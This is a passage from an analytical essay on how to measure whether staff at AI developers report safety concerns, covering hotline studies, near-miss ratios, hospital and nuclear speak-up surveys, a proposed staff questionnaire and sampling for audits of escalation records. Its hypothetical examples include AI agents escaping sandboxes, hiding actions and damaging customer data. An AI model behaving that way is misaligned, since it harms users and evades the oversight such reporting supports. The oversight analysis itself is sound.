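In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Stubben and Welch describe an earlier version of the study. In that version, a company one standard deviation above average in hotline use had 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4 per cent less in settlements. Companies with weaker corporate governance, or with more signs of managed earnings in their accounts, used their hotlines less.

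These are correlations, and well-run companies may both promote their hotlines and avoid lawsuits. The reports were also very different from warnings about an AI model. About 55 per cent concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, 8 per cent concerned workplace safety, and fewer than 1 per cent concerned accounting, although Congress had required the hotlines because of accounting fraud. The study gives reason to doubt that a high count is a bad sign, but it doesn't establish what count would be normal at an AI developer.

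In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act began to offer money to people who reported financial wrongdoing to the authorities, and accounting reports then became a smaller share of hotline traffic. Stubben and Welch do not show that the Act caused this, but staff who stop reporting internally may have gone to a regulator. Under SB 53, a fall in internal flags could likewise mean that some employees have gone to the Attorney General.

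### The accident triangle

The near-miss ratio comes from industrial safety. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, published a triangle based on accident records. For every serious injury, he found 29 minor injuries and 300 events that hurt nobody. In the 1960s Frank Bird and George Germain proposed a new version with one serious injury, 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses. Safety managers concluded from these figures that the proportions are roughly constant, and that small and large accidents have the same causes, so preventing the small ones prevents the large ones in proportion.

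If the ratio of near misses to harmful events were constant, filtering would be easy to measure. At a ratio of nine to one, a developer with 45 harmful events would have had 405 near misses, and an inspector could subtract the number reported to find how many were missing from the reports.

The evidence for a constant ratio is poor. *Pyramid Power* (Rebbitt, 2014) notes that Heinrich's data no longer exist and that his definitions of serious and minor injuries are unclear. Later studies found different ratios, and British figures from the 1990s varied widely between industries. For each injury serious enough to report, food manufacturers had 48 events without injury, a hospital had 195 and construction had 3,569.

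Part of this variation comes from how people separate near misses from harmful events. If a developer decides that an agent reading a confidential file is itself a harm, some of last year's near misses become harmful events and the ratio drops, even though nothing in the sandbox has changed. Near misses and harmful events can also have different causes. A team might fix the password leak behind most of its near misses but not the rarer fault that lets an agent damage customers' data, and the near-miss ratio would then fall because of good engineering.

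The best large test of the triangle comes from mining. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) tested whether lesser incidents at 27,446 American mines in one year predicted a death in the next, using data from 2000 to 2012. It found that each additional permanently disabling injury multiplied the odds of a fatal year by 6.6, and each additional incident without injury raised the odds by 8 per cent. But larger mines have more incidents of every kind. Once Yorio and Moore allowed for hours worked and for the other types of incident, the increases shrank to 37 per cent and 2 per cent. Whether the results formed a neat triangle depended on how they graded severity. Under the regulator's own categories, injuries that led to no lost working days predicted deaths better than injuries that did. When they grouped the mines by working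 days lost, the risk rose in the expected order.

So minor events do carry some information about major ones, at least in mines, but the ratio between them isn't fixed. Rebbitt's own proposal holds up better against this criticism. He suggests that each company calculate its normal ratio from a rolling 12 months of its own data and look more closely when the ratio goes above or below set limits. He thinks the ratio of near-miss reports to injuries and damage is especially useful for checking how well reporting works at different sites. He also cites a study of American construction in which states with low injury rates tended to have high death rates. Other researchers attribute this kind of mismatch to poor injury reporting. A sprained wrist is easier to leave out of the statistics than a death, and a falling near-miss ratio is suspicious for the same reason.

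### A developer whose flags fall from 400 to 220

Suppose a developer records 400 flags in the year before a reporting law begins, of which 360 are near misses and 40 are harmful events. The next year it records 220, of which 175 are near misses and 45 are harmful events. The number of flags has fallen by 45 per cent, and the near-miss ratio has fallen from 9 near misses per harmful event to about 3.9.

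Almost all of the change is in the near misses, which fell by just over half. The five extra harmful events could easily be due to chance. Filtering should produce this pattern if people start reporting only the events they cannot hide. If the developer had become safer instead, both numbers would more likely have fallen.

Several innocent explanations also fit:

- Engineers may have closed one leak that caused many harmless escapes.
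- New monitoring software may stop agents at the sandbox wall, so that no member of staff has anything to flag.
- The safety team may have tidied its categories when the law arrived, merging duplicate tickets or dropping trivial ones.
- The company may have run fewer risky tests that year.

Most of the innocent explanations for a drop in near misses would leave other evidence. If a repair caused the drop, near misses of the kind it addressed should fall soon after the repair, while other kinds continue as before. Applying the new definitions to old tickets would show whether a change of category explains the drop. If near misses fell across every team and every type of event in the month of the lawyers' first training session, the innocent explanations would look much weaker.

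The invented developer's ratio of 3.9 in its bad year means little by itself. About 70 per cent of the English hospital reports that Howell and colleagues studied involved no harm, or roughly 2.4 harmless incidents for each harmful one. The developer's bad year would look healthy compared with those hospitals.

Chance affects the ratio more when harmful events are rarer. If events happen independently, an approximate 95 per cent range for the ratio runs from the ratio divided by *k* to the ratio multiplied by *k*, where *k* = exp(1.96 × √(1/N + 1/H)), N is the number of near misses and H is the number of harmful events. The width of the range depends mostly on the smaller of N and H. The table applies the formula to this developer and to one with about a tenth as many events.

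| Developer and year | Near misses | Harmful events | Ratio | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, before the law | 360 | 40 | 9.0 | 6.5 to 12.5 |
| Large, after the law | 175 | 45 | 3.9 | 2.8 to 5.4 |
| Small, before the law | 36 | 4 | 9.0 | 3.2 to 25 |
| Small, after the law | 18 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.3 to 9.7 |

Chance is a poor explanation for the fall at the larger developer, where the two ranges do not overlap, but it could explain a similar fall at the smaller one, where they overlap widely. A single harmful event can also change the smaller developer's ratio substantially. With 36 near misses, the ratio is 12 if there are three harmful events, 9 if there are four and 7.2 if there are five. If there are none, the ratio is undefined, and the company would have to use the near-miss share of all flags instead.

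Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because events at an AI developer often come in clusters. One badly configured sandbox can produce thirty near misses in a weekend. Edmondson's findings are a reason to split the figures by quarter or by team, but doing so makes each count smaller and noisier.

### Counting flags at an AI developer

US law lists events that mines must report even when nobody is hurt, including an unplanned roof fall and a fire that the crew doesn't put out within 30 minutes of discovering it. AI developers have no list this definite. Wei and Heim found no consensus on what counts as an AI "incident" as of July 2025, and SB 53 has since defined only the most serious kind. If fifty copies of an agent try the same stray password on the same night, one company might record a single near miss and another might record fifty.

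The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that vague definitions lead companies to report inconsistently, so nobody can compare their figures. It also expects many near misses to fall below the threshold for formal reporting and would prefer companies to share them voluntarily. Voluntary sharing may well produce franker discussion, but it would not produce a count unless the members first agreed on what to count.

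Companies can also use definitions to avoid reporting. Wei and Heim give an example from cybersecurity. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their breach-notification laws, and companies then did not report thefts in which the intruder had also taken the encryption key. A count of reported breaches in those states would have been misleadingly low. Inside a company, a manager who knows that the board watches the flag count can also inflate it with trivial tickets.

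There are also too few companies to compare. Howell and colleagues had 148 trusts and still found only weak patterns, while SB 53 covers a handful of developers that differ in size, products and working habits. In practice, a developer can only be usefully compared with its own past, and developers are changing quickly.

Suppose the developer in the example grew from 2,000 staff to 3,000 between the two years. Its flags per 100 staff per quarter would have fallen from 5 to about 1.8, a drop of 63 per cent instead of 45. If the thousand new people all work in sales and never work with models, that figure exaggerates the change, and the company should divide by technical staff alone. Growth in agent use can hide a decline in the flag rate. If agents worked four times as many hours in the second year, they had far more chances to go wrong, and a steady 400 flags would mean that flags per agent-hour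 had fallen by 75 per cent. A careful analyst would report both flags per 100 technical staff and flags per million agent-hours. A filtering explanation is more convincing when both have dropped.

Many flags never enter any count. The invented engineer first raised the sandbox escape in a team chat, and it became countable only because a colleague opened a ticket. Under OpenAI's policy, safety concerns go to discussion first, so those settled in conversation may leave no entry. That is a sensible way to run a research team, but it means a reporting law could raise the count by making people open tickets for matters they used to settle in chat, even as they became more guarded about what they wrote.

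Report counts are hard to interpret when employees can raise concerns through several channels. OpenAI lists managers, HR, Compliance and Legal as alternatives to its anonymous line. Anthropic has described three main channels for safety concerns, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). A concern raised through two channels can be counted twice. If a company counts only hotline reports, a shift from the hotline to managers will look like a drop in concerns.

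No frontier developer appears to publish any of the six measures. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies, but a policy doesn't show how many people used the channels it describes. The Frontier Model Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but those categories don't include the number of flags their staff raise. California's yearly reports will cover only what reaches the state, so a developer's internal total, including its near misses, will stay private unless the company releases it.

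## The view that staff should be surveyed

If an engineer mentions a sandbox escape on the phone instead of opening a ticket, the company's flag count is one lower than it would have been, and no record explains why. Even an inspector with access to every message in the company would not find the concern, but the engineer still knows about it and someone could ask. This is the argument for speak-up surveys, which are questionnaires on whether staff feel able to raise concerns and expect a response.

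Surveys can also provide evidence of motive. At Meta, the apparent reason for the lawyers' edits became known only through the designers' private chat. The designers could have been asked about it in a questionnaire at the time.

### What hospitals ask

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) released a hospital survey on safety culture in 2004 and revised it in 2019. *AHRQ Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture Version 2.0* (Sorra, Yount and colleagues, 2019) explains how to run the revised survey. The survey has 40 questions, and 32 of them are used to calculate ten scores, three of which concern speaking up and reporting. The table paraphrases the questions for those three scores.

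| Score | What staff rate |
|---|---|
| Response to error | Whether staff feel that colleagues or managers hold mistakes against them |
| Response to error | Whether reporting an event feels like writing up the person instead of the problem |
| Response to error | Whether the unit concentrates on learning, not blame |
| Response to error | Whether staff involved in errors lack support |
| Communication openness | Whether staff speak up about things that could harm patients' care |
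| Communication openness | Whether they speak up when someone more senior does something unsafe |
| Communication openness | Whether senior people are open to their concerns |
| Communication openness | Whether staff are afraid to ask questions when something seems wrong |
| Reporting of events | How often staff report a mistake that someone caught before it reached the patient |
| Reporting of events | How often they report a mistake that reached the patient and could have done harm, but did not |

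Most answers are on a five-point scale. For each question, analysts calculate the share of people who gave one of the two favourable answers, then average those shares to get the score. The last two questions are about near misses, so they are closest to the invented engineer's situation. Respondents to AHRQ's *Hospital Survey Version 2.0* also state how many events they reported in the past 12 months.

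In the 2024 results, 284,036 people at 445 hospitals answered. AONL's *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores* puts favourable responses at 64 per cent for response to error and more than 80 per cent for teamwork. Hospitals choose whether to submit their data, and the results do not represent all American hospitals, according to AHRQ's *SOPS Hospital Database*. But a federal patient safety measure now requires hospitals to survey all their staff on safety culture every year or every two years, according to AHRQ's *SOPS® Hospital Survey*. Hospitals that choose every two years must run a shorter survey of selected units in between.

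England's NHS surveys its staff every autumn, and every trust has to take part. Four of the survey's questions make up a score for raising concerns. Two others are only for staff who have experienced violence or harassment at work, and cover whether they or a colleague reported it. The table gives the percentage of favourable answers, or "yes" answers for the last two, from the national results the NHS (2026) published in March.

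| Question | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice | 75.2 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| I am confident my organisation would address that concern | 59.5 | 56.8 | 55.5 |
| I feel safe to speak up about anything that concerns me here | 62.1 | 61.8 | 60.3 |
| I am confident my organisation would address what I spoke up about | 49.8 | 49.5 | 47.6 |
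| Physical violence: I or a colleague reported it | 71.5 | 74.7 | 75.4 |
| Harassment, bullying or abuse: I or a colleague reported it | 48.9 | 54.0 | 54.9 |

In both pairs of questions about concerns, the share of people who felt safe speaking up was 13 to 16 percentage points higher than the share who expected anything to happen. So some hospital staff probably stay silent because they think reporting is pointless. Some staff at an AI developer will stay silent for the same reason, and that silence isn't legal filtering.

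The same survey found that 86 per cent of staff thought their organisation encouraged them to report errors and near misses, while 59 per cent thought it treated the people involved fairly. Patient Safety Learning, which campaigns on the subject, calls this a significant disconnect between what organisations tell staff and how staff expect to be treated. The gap is real, but the other 41 per cent include people who neither agreed nor disagreed, who may never have been involved in an error.

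### Whether the scores predict anything

Hospitals with better speak-up scores receive only slightly more incident reports, and the difference should be larger if the scores measure candour well. Besides the weak links with encouragement and punishment, Howell and colleagues found a correlation of 0.20 between a trust's reporting rate and staff saying they received feedback on changes, and no significant link with staff saying the trust treated people fairly. Even the share of staff who said they had reported an incident in the last month correlated at only 0.18 with reports per 100 admissions. Some of that mismatch comes from comparing one month of staff answers with a year of reports per admission, but it still suggests that a survey and a reporting system at the same hospital can give quite different results.

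Results for individual workers are weaker still. *Safety culture and adverse event reporting in Ghanaian healthcare facilities* found a correlation of 0.06 between how often people reported events and how they rated the response to error, and no significant correlation between reporting and communication openness. *Patient Safety Culture and Its Work-Related Predictors Among Hemodialysis Nurses*, a Saudi study, found that nurses who had reported more than 21 events were less likely to rate the safety culture well than nurses who had reported none. They may have worked in worse units, or reporting may have taught them what happens to reports. In either case, a low score can come from the people who speak up most.

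The evidence linking safety culture to harm is weaker than it first appears. Vikan, Haugen and colleagues (2023), in *The association between patient safety culture and adverse events*, reviewed 34 studies and found that 76 per cent of them linked higher culture scores with fewer adverse events. But this percentage gives every study equal weight, and many of the studies tested a dozen scores at once, which makes chance findings more likely. One of them, by Fan (2016), reported correlations as strong as −0.96 from only seven hospitals. A 2013 meta-analysis by Groves, which the review cites, combined ten studies and found no significant link.

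One study in the review, Camargo (2012), is more directly relevant to flags. It compared staff survey scores at 62 American emergency departments with events researchers found in patients' charts. Departments with better scores had no fewer preventable injuries, but significantly more near misses that somebody had caught in time. The near misses came from charts, so the result doesn't depend on how willing staff were to file reports. It fits the idea that people in open departments step in sooner, although it is one result among many.

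None of this work tested whether a survey can detect legal filtering, and none of the hospital questions above mentions a lawyer. A fall in AHRQ-style scores at an AI developer would justify asking more questions, but layoffs or an unpopular chief executive could equally cause one.

### How the nuclear regulator asks

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) goes further than hospital regulators because it questions workers itself and can act on their answers. In a 1996 policy statement, it called on plant owners to maintain a "safety-conscious work environment", where managers encourage people to raise safety concerns, review each one promptly, rank it by its importance to safety, and tell the person who raised it what they decided. The statement is not binding, but a separate regulation forbids retaliation.

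NRC inspectors interview workers when they check how well a plant finds and fixes its problems. They ask whether a worker would raise a safety concern and by what route, how managers have responded in the past, and whether the worker knows of anyone who held back or suffered for speaking up. Asking about colleagues is useful because frightened workers can answer without admitting their own fear. If interviews and complaints suggest that workers have stopped raising concerns, the NRC can send the plant's owner a chilling-effect letter. In the letter, which is normally public, the NRC tells the owner to explain how it will fix the problem.

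The best-known case is Millstone, Northeast Utilities' three-reactor plant in Connecticut. Workers there had complained for years about safety practices and the treatment of people who objected. One of them, the engineer George Galatis, was the subject of a *Time* cover story in March 1996. By that spring, all three reactors were out of service. In October the NRC ordered the company to write a plan for handling employees' concerns and to hire an independent monitor, subject to the NRC's approval.

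The monitor, Little Harbor Consultants, interviewed employees, examined how managers handled individual concerns, and reported to the NRC in public meetings. The company had to show that workers were willing to raise concerns, that managers resolved them, that its confidential concerns programme worked, and that managers could recognise and deal with retaliation. Unit 3 restarted in 1998 and Unit 2 in 1999, but Unit 1 never restarted.

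Millstone is the clearest precedent for a regulator requiring that staff be willing to speak up and an outsider assessing whether they are. The monitor could return to the same departments and compare what people told it with how managers had handled real concerns. But employees knew that their plant would stay closed until the NRC was satisfied, so even worried workers had a reason to report that things were improving.

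In March 2016 the NRC sent a letter about Watts Bar, a Tennessee Valley Authority plant in Tennessee, after concluding that the operations department, which runs the reactors, had a chilled work environment. Operators did not feel free to raise safety concerns through every available route without fear of retaliation. The finding concerned a single department, and an average for the whole site might have hidden the problem, as Edmondson's work on hospital units suggests.

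Both cases were about retaliation. An AI engineer whose manager thanks her for flagging a concern and then asks her to phone next time would truthfully tell an NRC inspector that she is willing to raise concerns.

### What AI staff have told researchers

Little survey evidence from AI developers is public. In *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) drew on an anonymous survey by OAISIS, now called AIWI. They state that AI employees did not know of channels for reporting concerns or feared retaliation for using them. They promised a fuller analysis later but give no percentages, so the finding does not show how common either problem was. OAISIS also co-published the paper, and people who answer a campaign group's survey may be more worried than their colleagues.

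The quotations are more informative. One employee expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination" from using official channels. Another had not known of any government channel and thought that using one would break a confidentiality agreement. The second employee's fear was legal, but it was about going outside the company, and the survey came before SB 53.

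Developers' own documents contain few promises to survey staff. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety frameworks of twelve developers. For speak-up culture, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 90 per cent, Microsoft and xAI scored 75, and the other eight scored 25 or less. The high scores were for channels and promises, such as Anthropic's commitment to let staff report breaches of its framework anonymously. Stelling and colleagues stress that a company's practice may be better or worse than its documents suggest.

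The only staff survey mentioned is one that xAI says it may carry out. It would ask employees for their views on future developments in AI, not whether they can raise concerns. NVIDIA's framework comes closer by describing interviews with engineering teams about early warning signs of risk, but these interviews are about the technology, not what happens after someone raises a warning.

### Ten questions for an AI developer

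An AI developer would need different questions, and could usefully model them on research in Swiss hospitals. *Speaking up about patient safety in psychiatric hospitals* (Schwappach and Niederhauser, 2019) reports on 817 questionnaires that measured separately how often staff had a safety concern, how often they voiced one and how often they kept one back. Separate measures distinguish people who raised nothing because nothing went wrong from people who raised nothing out of caution.

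The questions below adapt that idea, and all cover the last six months. A "concern" means any model behaviour or safeguard failure that the respondent thought someone with power to act should know about.

| | Question | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How many concerns did you have? | Gives the number to divide by |
| 2 | How many did you put in writing, raise only aloud, or raise with nobody? | Measures silence directly |
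| 3 | Did anyone ask you to move a concern from writing to a call or meeting? | Finds flags that nobody wrote down |
| 4 | Did anyone ask you to copy in a lawyer, or address a concern to one, when you were not seeking legal advice? | Finds rerouting |
| 5 | Did anyone ask you to reword a concern? Was the new wording more accurate, less accurate or neither? | Separates softening from correction |
| 6 | Did anyone lower the severity grade of a concern without new technical evidence that you know of? | Finds downgrading |
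| 7 | What reason did the person give: accuracy, speed, secrecy, bad publicity, lawsuits or reporting duties, something else, or none? | Separates legal from other motives |
| 8 | If you kept back or softened a concern yourself, was it because it seemed minor, you expected no response, you feared for your position, or you did not want to create a legal record? | Separates legal caution from fear and futility |
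| 9 | Did you report an ordinary product fault with no safety side, and did anyone make any of the same requests about it? | Shows what is merely company habit |
| 10 | After your most recent concern, did anyone tell you what they had decided? | Checks for a response |

General fear should appear mainly in answers to question 8, as worry about one's position. Legal filtering should appear as requests reported under questions 3 to 6, with a legal reason given under question 7, and it can appear among people who aren't afraid. Question 5 is fair to the company's lawyers because an engineer may agree, in answering it, that "hid it" was a guess and that the edit improved the ticket.

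Suppose 300 technical staff answer the survey and 120 of them had at least one concern. Of those 120, 36 say someone asked them to move a concern to a call, and 18 of the 36 say the reason given was legal. The correct rate for such requests is 36 out of 120, or 30 per cent. Dividing by all 300 respondents would give 12 per cent, and that figure would fall in a half-year when fewer staff had concerns, even if managers behaved the same. Suppose also that 240 people reported an ordinary product fault and 24 of them, or 10 per cent, got the same request. At that rate, some managers' general preference for talking would account for about 12 of the 36 requests. The 18 reports of a legal reason, from 15 per cent of staff with concerns, are the strongest evidence of filtering.

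Employees' answers about reasons are the weakest part of the set. A manager who wants to keep a concern off the record can say that a call is quicker. An employee who suspects that lawyers were the reason may be mistaken, as the colleague at Meta who guessed about a "paper trail" could have been. Employees may also think they can't repeat what a lawyer told them. The questionnaire should therefore include an instruction to report what happened to the concern and leave out the content of any legal advice.

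### Why ask about events

Survey answers about events are easier to check and to compare over time than answers about feelings. If an employee remembers being asked in May to move a ticket to a call, an investigator could look for the ticket. An employee's answer about whether they feel safe to speak up is a judgement about the future, which can change with their mood, their manager or last week's news. Answers about events mean roughly the same thing from one year to the next. If 10 per cent of people with a concern had a request to move a ticket to a call last year and 30 per cent had one this year, something at the company has probably changed.

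In the NHS results, answers about feelings and answers about reporting moved in opposite directions. Between 2021 and 2025, the share of staff who felt secure raising clinical concerns fell by four points, while the share of incidents that victims said they or a colleague had reported rose by about four points for violence and six for harassment. Both trends may be right, because violence and unsafe clinical practice are different subjects. But anyone who had inferred reporting from feelings alone would have wrongly concluded that reporting of violence fell.

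Respondents asked about events forget minor incidents and tend to date memorable ones too recently, so they may report an escape from eight months ago in a survey covering the last six. A one-month window would reduce these errors but catch few concerns in a company of a few hundred engineers, so six months is a compromise.

People also struggle with questions about what others do. In *Patient Safety Culture and Safety Attitudes in the Estonian Context*, 44 per cent of those who took the Estonian version of the AHRQ survey gave no usable answer on how often staff report a mistake caught before it reaches the patient. Many probably didn't know. The ten questions mostly avoid this problem by asking about the respondent's own experience, although respondents may never have found out that a colleague downgraded their flag after it left the team.

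### When the frightened do not answer

Employees who are afraid to raise a concern may also be afraid to fill in a questionnaire about it. Suppose 40 per cent of a developer's staff answer a survey, and 10 per cent of them report fear. Among the 60 per cent who stay silent, 30 per cent feel it. The true share is

0.40 × 10% + 0.60 × 30% = 4% + 18% = 22%,

more than twice the published figure. In a company of 800 people, 32 would have reported fear while another 144 felt it and said nothing.

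Nobody knows what share of the silent staff were afraid, so the 30 per cent is only an assumption. If none of them were, the figure for all staff would be 4 per cent, and if all of them were, it would be 64 per cent. The survey answers alone cannot narrow that range, which is always as wide as the share of staff who did not reply. Even the NHS survey, with more than 750,000 responses from trusts, had a response rate of 49 per cent in 2025. Its analysts weight the results for occupation and the size of each trust, but this does not correct for nurses who stayed silent because they were nervous.

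Changes in survey scores can mislead even more than the scores themselves. If 200 people in a company of 1,000 are afraid, and 60 per cent of both the frightened staff and the rest answer a survey, it will correctly show that 20 per cent are afraid. If 300 are afraid a year later, but only 45 of them answer, along with 350 of the other 700, the survey will show 11 per cent. The published figure will have almost halved even though the number of frightened staff has risen by half. The only warning will be the drop in the response rate from 60 to about 40 per cent, so a developer that publishes its scores should also publish response rates, ideally for each large department.

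An outside interviewer could also contact a random sample of those who did not reply. If 50 of them agree to talk and 15 report fear, the 30 per cent assumed in the first example would have data behind it, although the most frightened may refuse the interview too. Such follow-up requires knowing who has replied. Sorra and colleagues distinguish an anonymous survey, which cannot link answers to people, from a confidential one, whose administrators can make the link but promise not to reveal it. A confidential survey allows reminders and follow-up, but staff may be less comfortable with it. At a company facing lawsuits, they would reasonably wonder whether a court could order someone to hand over the list.

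### Small teams and outside administrators

Anonymity can fail even without a list. The people most likely to see a model misbehave may work in a team of six. If five of them answer and the results show that 20 per cent had a severity grade lowered, the manager who lowered it can probably name the person. Questions about job and length of service make people easier to identify, since a company may have only one security engineer who joined last spring.

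Survey firms usually withhold results for groups below a minimum size, such as ten respondents, but readers can sometimes work out a withheld result by subtraction. For example, a company might publish a total of 12 "yes" answers from 90 people. If the teams large enough to report account for 11 of those answers from 85 people, the remaining team of five must have given one. To prevent this, the administrators have to withhold a second team's results as well.

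Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, protects individuals in a different way. In a common version, each person privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads and tells the truth if it lands tails. A "yes" therefore doesn't reveal whether that person's true answer is "yes". If 60 per cent of all answers are "yes", about 50 points come from the coin and 10 from the half who answered truthfully, so the true figure is around 20 per cent. This estimate is less precise than one from a direct question. With 100 respondents, the margin of error is about 19 points either way, against 8 for a direct question. That might be precise enough for a survey of a whole developer, but it would be far too imprecise for one team.

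A more practical answer is for an outsider to run the survey and pool results across companies. Sorra and colleagues note that an outside vendor can make results more credible and that staff may trust it more with their answers. NHS England, which oversees the health service, had the research company IQVIA run the 2025 survey of its own employees. NHS England (2026) reports that 66 per cent completed it, compared with 49 per cent across the service as a whole. Office staff may find the survey easier to answer than ward staff do, so the higher rate can't be attributed to IQVIA without more evidence. A public body could also run the survey, as Norway's offshore safety regulator does for workers in its industry.

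AHRQ's database is a possible model for pooling results. Each hospital gets a private report comparing its results with everyone's, while the public sees the combined figures. Five AI developers could do the same for their safety teams. Suppose each has 40 respondents who had a concern, and that 40 per cent of them were asked to move a concern to a call at one developer, compared with 5 per cent at each of the others. The pooled figure is 24 people out of 200, or 12 per cent. Publishing only the pooled figure would protect the respondents, but also the developer with the problem, because the public could not tell which one it was. A regulator that wanted to act would need the separate results, at least in confidence.

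Outside administrators would also need a rule for comments. The AHRQ survey ends with a free-text box, and an AI engineer might use it to describe a model escape that nobody had reported. If the administrator passes the comment on, the company may have "discovered" an incident under SB 53, and the 15-day reporting period may begin. Deleting the comment could leave a real danger unaddressed. It would probably be simplest to drop the box and direct people to a separate reporting channel, with a warning that the survey team will not act on individual answers.

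## The view that outsiders should read the raw records

An engineer can answer every survey question honestly without knowing that someone rewrote her ticket after it left her team. The ticket's edit history would show the change. Some people therefore want outsiders to read the escalation record itself, including the first messages, the drafts and the edits.

The argument is that summaries don't reveal successful filtering. Suppose someone rewords the sandbox ticket so that it no longer mentions the agent hiding anything. The safety team grades severity from the new wording, the board's quarterly slide repeats that grade, and the flag count still includes the ticket. These summaries are consistent because they all come from the edited version, so only someone who reads both versions can see that the mention of deception was removed.

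A comparison of this kind has already happened at an AI developer, although it did not involve a staff member's flag. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models and gave a private version to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two differed. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said that this was more likely too high than too low, but that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

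METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but it also thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Nobody has shown that the public wording had a legal motive, and it may have been accurate. But people who read only the public version could not tell how close the company's own estimate was to two.

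Outsiders can also see drafts. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, the company gave it redacted passages and a draft internal review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* still concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

### What auditors ask for

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors use confidential information to check developers' safety claims. The auditors would see governance records, interview staff, and examine models, training processes and the use of computing power. The paper points out that public information rarely reveals "whether negative findings were softened or withheld".

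The paper describes four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. It recommends the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors see more confidential material, rely less on what the company tells them and assess the company as a whole. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. An audit of escalation records in the next few years could therefore catch careless or habitual filtering, but it might miss filtering that a company is determined to hide.

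Brundage and colleagues also suggest that, to protect secrets, a few auditors could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI tool could summarise material that the company cannot share directly. A summary would do little to help auditors detect rewording, because it replaces the words they need to compare. A tool that listed every change between two versions would help more.

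Several of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that assess AI companies, so they stand to benefit from more auditing. Their proposal does try to limit auditors' dependence on the companies, by calling for auditors to disclose financial ties and for standard terms that stop a company from seeking out a favourable auditor.

### An audit of escalation records

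At the invented developer, such an audit could have six steps.

1. List the channels. The auditors ask the company for every route by which staff raise safety concerns. They check its list against the IT department's inventory of messaging and ticketing software, and ask a few engineers where they would really go. The list has to include team chats, because the sandbox flag began in one.

2. Draw a random sample. The auditors take a frozen copy of each channel's index, including closed, merged and deleted entries, and choose from it with their own random numbers. A chat has no index of flags, so they pick random days and read everything that the relevant teams wrote on them. Searching for words such as "escaped" would miss the flags whose authors chose milder words.

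3. Trace each flag from the first message to the final grade. For the sandbox escape, the auditors would put the engineer's chat message, the ticket, Wednesday's grade, the lawyers' decision and the board's slide on one timeline.

4. Compare the versions. Two reviewers separately mark each edit as making the warning weaker, stronger or neither, and note whether anyone had added technical evidence first. At this stage they should not know whether a lawyer was involved.

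5. Log whatever the company withholds as privileged. Each entry gives the date, the author, the recipients, the general subject and the reason for withholding the document.

6. Interview the people who raised the flags, without their managers. The auditors show each person the final version and ask whether it still describes what they saw. They also ask whether a phone call or meeting came before the first written message.

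The fourth step needs a comparison group, because honest corrections may also weaken most warnings. Suppose the reviewers find 40 edits that changed the strength of a safety flag, and 32 of them (80 per cent) weakened it. Of 40 similar edits to tickets about ordinary product faults, 22 (55 per cent) weakened the ticket. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. But if new technical evidence came before 25 of the 32 weakening edits, only seven still need an explanation, and the auditors should interview the people who wrote those seven flags first.

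### What a sample of 150 can show

If a share *p* of all records has been altered, the chance that a random sample of *n* records contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For *p* = 2 per cent and *n* = 150, this is 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95 per cent. The formula assumes a very large collection of records.

| Share of records altered | Chance that a sample of 150 contains one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
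|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 53% | 598 |
| 1% | 78% | 299 |
| 2% | 95% | 149 |
| 5% | Over 99.9% | 59 |

The odds are slightly better in a small collection. If a developer has 400 flags and eight of them are altered, a sample of 150 has about a 98 per cent chance of including at least one of the eight. With so few flags, though, the auditors could read them all, and two people tracing five flags a day each would finish in 40 working days. Sampling matters more for chat messages, which can run to millions.

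Auditors also have to recognise an altered record when they see it. If 2 per cent of records are altered and auditors recognise only half of those they read, their chance of finding at least one in a sample of 150 falls from 95 to 78 per cent, as if only 1 per cent were altered. A clean sample does not clear the company either, because 150 clean records drawn from 10,000 are still compatible with about 200 altered ones in the full set.

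Showing that filtering has increased since a law took effect is harder than finding one example. Suppose auditors find three altered records in a sample of 150 from before SB 53 and nine in a sample of 150 from after it. The rate has risen from 2 to 6 per cent, but the approximate 95 per cent range for the difference runs from just below zero to about 8 percentage points, so the increase could still be due to chance.

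Auditors can improve their odds of finding filtering by reading more of the records where it is most likely. Suppose 80 of the 400 flags have the grade just below the one that goes to the lawyers. A random sample of 150 would include about 30 of these. If someone downgraded eight flags to that grade, auditors who read all 80 would see all eight. They would need to weight their results, because the sample would no longer represent all flags equally.

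This arithmetic omits concerns that nobody wrote down. The interviews might uncover some of them, but only if the auditors happen to speak to the people who had them.

### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

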